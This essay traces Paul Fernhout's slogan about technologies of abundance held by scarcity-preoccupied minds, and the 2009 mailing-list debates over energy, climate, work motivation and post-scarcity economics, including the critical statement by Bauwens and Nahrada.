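A basic income of $24,000 a year for about 8.1 billion people would cost roughly $195 trillion a year, far more than the roughly $110 trillion the world produced in 2024. For the United States alone, it would cost about $8 trillion, or 28% of national output, which is more than the federal government spent in 2024. Redirecting a trillion-dollar military budget would cover about $245 a month per American, but Fernhout wants to spend that money on infrastructure.

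The worldwide version depends on the abundance Fernhout expects. A $24,000 payment would be a third of average output per person only if that average rose from about $13,700 to $72,000. That would take about 84 years at 2% annual growth, or 17 years at 10%. A smaller payment in poor countries, where living costs are lower, could start much sooner.

In 2015 Fernhout took part in a proposal to the Open Technology Fund, which uses US government money to support uncensored internet access. The proposal was for an Android version of NarraFirma, free software that helps communities collect and make sense of their members' stories. Phones would pass the stories to other phones nearby without using the internet. The fund turned the proposal down. Its reviewers saw no evidence that people in censored countries needed the tool, and they wanted the security risks addressed earlier. Fernhout later posted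 the rejection on Slashdot in case the idea was useful to someone.

### What would still be scarce

A post on The Motte, a discussion forum, argues that if machines supplied whatever people asked for, one person could ask for enough of something to tie up most of the world's factories for decades. The writer concludes that a central authority would have to decide what people can have. The post doesn't discuss Fernhout, but he had given a partial answer in a 2009 parody that he reposted on Slashdot. In the parody, most things are free, and everyone gets $2,000 a month for the few that still need rationing. The budget stops anyone from ordering a billion cars, and no official has to approve each request.

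Money wouldn't make the remaining things less scarce, though. If everyone had $2,000 a month and a town had 100 houses by the sea, the rent would rise until only 100 households were willing to pay it. People with other wealth would still tend to get the houses.

Abundance can also cause some problems directly. In autumn 2025 Fernhout pointed out that human tastes for sugar, fat and novelty evolved when these were scarce, and now lead people to overeat and scroll through endless feeds. He connected this to his formula, but it's a different kind of mismatch, because people can overeat even when they know food will remain plentiful.

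The political problem may be the hardest. Governments already restrict access to food, fuel and bank accounts to put pressure on opponents, even when there is no shortage. A basic income would give them another way to do this, since they could stop paying it. Workers who lose their pay unfairly can strike, and a government that needs their work and taxes has to take some notice. If machines did nearly all the work, a strike would have little effect on the government.

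## How the slogan spread and how readers answered it

Fernhout's sentence seems to have spread mainly because he attached it to so much of what he posted. A web search for the exact wording finds his own posts and comments and the pages about him on The World Transformed, but nobody quoting it independently. A few people may well have borrowed it in private emails, talks or defunct forums, which a search misses, but it clearly never became a common saying. Most of the arguments about the ideas behind it took place on mailing lists in 2009, before Fernhout had settled on the wording.

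### The mailing lists

Fernhout wrote mainly for two mailing lists that year. Open Manufacturing was for people who wanted to share designs for physical goods the way programmers share code. P2P Research was for people interested in peer production, in which volunteers make something together and let everyone use it, as with Wikipedia. One regular, Ryan Lanham, said P2P Research had about 200 members.

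In June 2009 Fernhout told the Open Manufacturing list that humanity's greatest threat was "powerful post-scarcity technology" in the hands of "scarcity-preoccupied minds". He said he wasn't the right person to popularize the idea and hoped more creative people would try, perhaps with guerrilla marketing.

By mid-August, four months before the December post that reads like a draft of the signature, Fernhout (2009) had written something very close to it in *no oil crisis?*. He said the biggest problem of the 21st century was that scarcity-preoccupied people held technologies of abundance and used them "to create artificial scarcities". The later version drops the artificial scarcities, which makes it shorter and easier to remember. It is also easier to agree with, since it no longer specifies what people do with the technologies.

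Fernhout often reused his material. He introduced the August passage as something he had just written to someone else, and he forwarded posts to a third list, called Post-Scarcity. In one of these, *Is there any point to staving off industrial apocalypse*, he wrote that the world was "so close to global abundance" and that the obstacle was mostly "scarcity ideology", plus a decade or two of hard work.

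Some readers thought well of Fernhout. In *The notion of a gift economy* (2009), a thread on the same list, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff asked for guests for his radio show, and Joseph Jackson, who was organizing a conference on open science, suggested Fernhout. This recommendation doesn't show that anyone was repeating his slogan.

### Oil, coal and climate

The most concrete objection was about energy. In June 2009 a member, apparently Michel Bauwens, founder of the P2P Foundation, posted two arguments about an "energy trap" and wrote that every proponent of abundance should answer them.

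John Robb, a writer on security and resilience, answered that solar power would arrive too late. He estimated that its cost halved only every 10.5 years, so it would take at least 20 years to match ordinary electricity prices. He thought it might compete around 2025 with electricity at ten times the price when he wrote. Until then, he expected expensive fuel to stop every attempt at growth.

The other came from Jeff Vail, who argued that switching to renewables would make the shortage worse at first, because building panels and turbines takes energy before they produce any. Suppose a panel takes two years to generate the energy used to make it. If the industry expands its stock of panels by 50% a year, making the new panels uses all the energy the old ones produce. If a panel takes only one year, half of that energy is left over.

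Fernhout answered with coal. He wrote that Germany had almost conquered the world in the 1940s on coal and the technology of the time, so he found it hard to believe that people with better technology couldn't manage a transition. He cited an estimate that known coal reserves could supply all the world's energy for 57 years. Even if affordable solar power was 20 years away, he wrote, coal could fill the gap, though he called the pollution "awful" and wanted it to end sooner. Peak oil was "an inconvenience, not a show stopper". (He did admit to being a little nervous about helium.)

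Fernhout was right about solar power. Its cost fell 90% between 2010 and 2024, halving roughly every four years. Lanham, who had called solar a "non-starter" and expected nuclear power to become the main source, conceded during the thread that his figures were two or three years old. Coal is a good answer to Vail if the only question is where the energy for the panels comes from.

In an exchange on the Open Manufacturing list, Josef Davies-Coates complained that this type of thinking assumed business-as-usual growth "whilst completely ignoring peak oil, climate change and economic collapse". Fernhout replied that climate change was another big inconvenience, and that the hard part was sharing its costs fairly. He thought it was too late for any politically likely cut in emissions to do much.

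He then estimated what fairness might cost. If artificial land in the ocean cost $1,000 per square meter, and each of 100 million displaced people needed 1,000 square meters, the total would be $100 trillion. He calculated that this, spread over a century, was about 1.5% of world output a year (1.7% is closer). He thought cheaper solutions were likely.

The estimate usefully shows that a very expensive remedy might be affordable. But it covers only lost land and leaves out heat, drought and failed harvests. It was also wrong to treat the warming as more or less settled, since climate scientists expect warming to roughly stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Running the whole world on coal for 20 years at the 2009 rate of energy use would emit roughly 900 billion tons of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by about 0.4°C. Fernhout meant the coal scenario as a worst case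 that would never happen, but his answer to the oil problem makes the climate problem worse, and he mostly dealt with the two problems separately.

He also saw that people might not choose a remedy even if they could afford it. In the same post, he brought up *Manna*, a story by Marshall Brain in which robots have taken most jobs and the government keeps the unemployed in huge windowless dormitories. Fernhout noted sadly that the dormitories looked cheaper than building anyone an island.

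Kevin Carson, an anarchist writer, had suggested that local industry, walkable towns and better buildings could cut energy use by 80%, and Fernhout agreed with the general idea. Stan Rhodes, another member, asked for the data and brought up the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a fuel when machines burn it more efficiently, because each unit of heat or motion gets cheaper. If the extra use always cancelled the whole saving, efficiency could never create a surplus. Eugen Leitl replied that regulation and high energy prices had reduced consumption in Germany. Economists mostly find that the extra use cancels only part of the saving, so Rhodes had a good objection to the 80% figure but not to efficiency itself.

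### Lanham's pessimism

Lanham's deeper doubt was about people. In the August oil thread, he saw no sign that humans "can or will learn", and he thought history showed many collapses and very little organized success. He had worked with citizens in many settings and knew how hard it was to get them to act, even in an obvious crisis.

Fernhout pointed to the movements against slavery and for civil rights, women's rights and the environment. He added that scientists had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible until shortly before the Wright brothers flew, and that people were now overlooking the fall in solar prices in the same way. He admitted that he had been gloomier twenty years earlier, when he wanted to build habitats in space or underwater partly so that some people would survive a nuclear war.

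Lanham had written that he liked stem cell transplants, jumbo jets and "laser-guided drone-launched anti-terrorist missiles". Fernhout replied that Lanham "had me with everything except the killer robots", and listed technologies that he said people were using in "ironically stupid" ways. The list included the weapons, and also AI that spies on people to protect a failing economic model when it could design better materials and drugs. South Korea was buying robot sentries with machine guns for its northern border, and Fernhout asked why it didn't use robots to make goods and ship them to North Korea for free.

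The item on the list that was by far the weakest was Fernhout's question about whether weaponized Lyme disease had accidentally infected President George W. Bush. Genetic studies indicate that the bacterium that causes Lyme disease was in North America tens of thousands of years before laboratories existed.

The history of reform is a fair reply to the claim that people never learn, but reform can be slow. American women won a constitutional right to vote 72 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and Fernhout thinks powerful technology leaves much less time than that. He also agreed with a good part of what Lanham said, writing that there was plenty to despair about on the social side, "Just not the technological side". They disagreed mostly about whether people would change in time, and falling solar prices aren't enough to show whether they will.

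### Would anyone bother to work?

In *Will abundance hurt motivation to create?*, Emlyn (2009) asked the Open Manufacturing list for research on the common worry that people would stop inventing things if nobody had to earn a living. Emlyn doubted the worry but didn't think that "just saying it aint so" was enough.

Fernhout recommended Alfie Kohn, who argues from psychological studies that rewards can reduce people's interest in a task. Fernhout then made his best-known point in the thread, asking "So, which is it?" of people who raise two conflicting objections. They first object that nobody will work and the garbage will pile up. When he answers that, they object that everyone will give away so much music, advice and software that paid musicians and doctors will go out of business.

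It's a good question to put to someone who makes both objections about the same work, but each could be true of different work. A society might get far more free songs than it needs and still have nobody to clean the sewers. Fernhout answered that people would drop some unpleasant tasks, redesign others to be enjoyable or automatic, and find some way to reward the rest, such as status. If nobody would pick oranges for low pay, growers could raise wages, build picking robots or breed trees that drop ripe fruit into troughs. This is plausible for oranges, though they might cost more for some years. Another reader mentioned the 19th-century novelist Edward Bellamy, who proposed shortening the shift for an unpopular job until people volunteered for it.

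Fernhout also argued that not everyone has to be creative. Debian, a free operating system, had thousands of maintainers and millions of users, so about one motivated person in a thousand was enough. That ratio works for designs, which cost almost nothing to copy, but not for nursing, where a thousand patients need many nurses.

Samantha Atkins was less confident. She wrote that relatively few people direct themselves, even among the very bright, and that the record of peoples who lived in natural paradises was "not encouraging". Nobody yet knew what most people would do. Emlyn replied that those peoples had lived in small, scattered groups, and that a connected world might have the opposite problem, with more people wanting to contribute than there were useful things for them to do.

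Fernhout called Atkins's comment "very insightful" and blamed schools, which he thought trained children out of directing themselves. He quoted John Taylor Gatto, a former New York teacher of the year, who claimed that 40% of Black Americans and 17% of white Americans couldn't read at all, far more than in 1940. Ben Lipkowitz looked up the national survey and found only that 14% of all adults had "below basic" prose literacy, a category that includes many people who can read simple texts. Fernhout then checked the figures by race and found that 30% of Black adults and 9% of white adults were in that category in 1992. He conceded that Gatto was wrong but maintained that the trend was shocking and that literacy was getting worse. Those figures had fallen to 24% and 7% by 2003.

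A later experiment gives some evidence on the original question. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 on a study that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. On average, the recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. That counts against the fear that people will stop working, but the recipients knew the money would end, and most couldn't have lived on it alone.

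### The statement by Bauwens and Nahrada

The most organized criticism came on 13 September 2009, when Franz Nahrada sent the P2P Research list *A joint statement on P2P and post-scarcity thinking* (Nahrada, 2009). He signed it for the Global Villages Network, and Bauwens signed it too. They also published it on the P2P Foundation's blog as *A statement on P2P and Post-Scarcity Thinking*.

They wrote that peer production was about "restoring the right balance between scarcity and abundance", not post-scarcity. Natural resources are scarce, and a wasteful economy is making them scarcer. Knowledge and culture could be abundant, but laws and business practices restrict access to them. People should therefore conserve natural resources and open up knowledge.

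Bauwens and Nahrada also denied that technology solves social problems by itself. Companies automate largely because they have to compete, so a community free of that pressure might decide to keep some manual work. A farming village might want to go on living as it always had, and the two men wanted it to be free to do so.

Their other reasons were political. Local activists had made them wary of the image of a "magical technical fix". They hoped to bring together the environmental, open knowledge and social justice movements, and thought that post-scarcity thinking left out what environmentalists and social justice campaigners cared about. They respected the people who held the hope, but thought that anyone making extraordinary claims should give others practical examples. They noted that the conclusions on the foundation's own wiki were based on existing projects.

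The statement names no one, but it objects to the "prominent place" that post-scarcity had on the list, and Fernhout had helped put it there. On 24 August, three weeks earlier, Fernhout had answered Bauwens in a thread about how many people the Earth can support. But other members discussed abundance too, and Bauwens had held a similar view for some time. In *Launch of Abundance*, a February post about plans for a journal of post-scarcity studies, Bauwens (2009) had already described scarcity and abundance as "a continuum". So the objection was probably aimed at Fernhout among others, but the archive doesn't show that he was the main target.

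Three days after the statement, Fernhout wrote to Bauwens that he agreed with most of Bauwens's points and concerns about automation. Bauwens replied amicably, and there was no obvious falling-out. Lanham (2009) replied to the statement on the day it appeared. He agreed with much of it and doubted that any magical fix was coming, but he warned against driving the abundance enthusiasts into a separate movement.

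Some of the criticism doesn't fit Fernhout well. He had written in June that the trouble with nuclear power was "more social than technological", and he worried about who would pay for rising seas. The demand for practical examples fits him much better. In the same June discussion he claimed that people could turn the Earth into a paradise with 1940s technology, and a working town would have been better evidence for that than German war production. But Bauwens and Nahrada's method of collecting existing projects would tend to miss possible abundance that nobody had tried to create.

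### The profile and the Slashdot signature

Fernhout reached a different audience through the site The World Transformed, probably in 2011. The site asked each participant which coming transformation people should focus on, and Fernhout chose coming to grips with technologies of abundance. According to the accompanying profile, Fernhout thought that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, combined 21st-century technology with economic beliefs from the 19th century or earlier. That criticism could have applied to many of the site's readers.

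Fernhout kept using the sentence for at least 15 more years. It appears in the body of his rejected 2015 funding proposal as well as in his signature. In spring 2026 he posted it in a Slashdot discussion of a $99,000 hypersonic missile, introducing it with "Time to trot out my sig again, sigh". He had recently seen a video by Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, and thought it was "awesome" to find someone else who understood the irony. The description he quoted says that AI will reflect the values of the people who make and use it, but it doesn't mention scarcity. Gawdat seems to have reached a similar view separately. Fernhout's delight also suggests that he didn't often come across people who shared his view.

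Slashdot comment scores, which run from −1 to 5, are the closest thing to a recent measure of how readers react to Fernhout. A registered user's comment normally starts at 1. The site picks some readers as temporary moderators, who can raise or lower the score one point at a time, with a label such as "Insightful". Of nine comments from around that time that are recognizably Fernhout's, seven had a score of 1 and two had a score of 3, both labeled "Insightful".

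The three comments that contained the sentence in their text all stood at 1. The two that did better were about the weakening link between jobs and income and about the robot-raised children in *Voyage from Yesteryear*. (One reader objected to Fernhout's remark that this upbringing had "actually" worked out well, since it happened in a novel. He conceded the point.)

Two moderators can create a two-point difference, and a score of 1 usually means that no moderator rated the comment, perhaps because it came late in the discussion. The nine comments also covered subjects as different as missiles, computer history and internet censorship, so a moderator who liked one may have had no opinion about scarcity.
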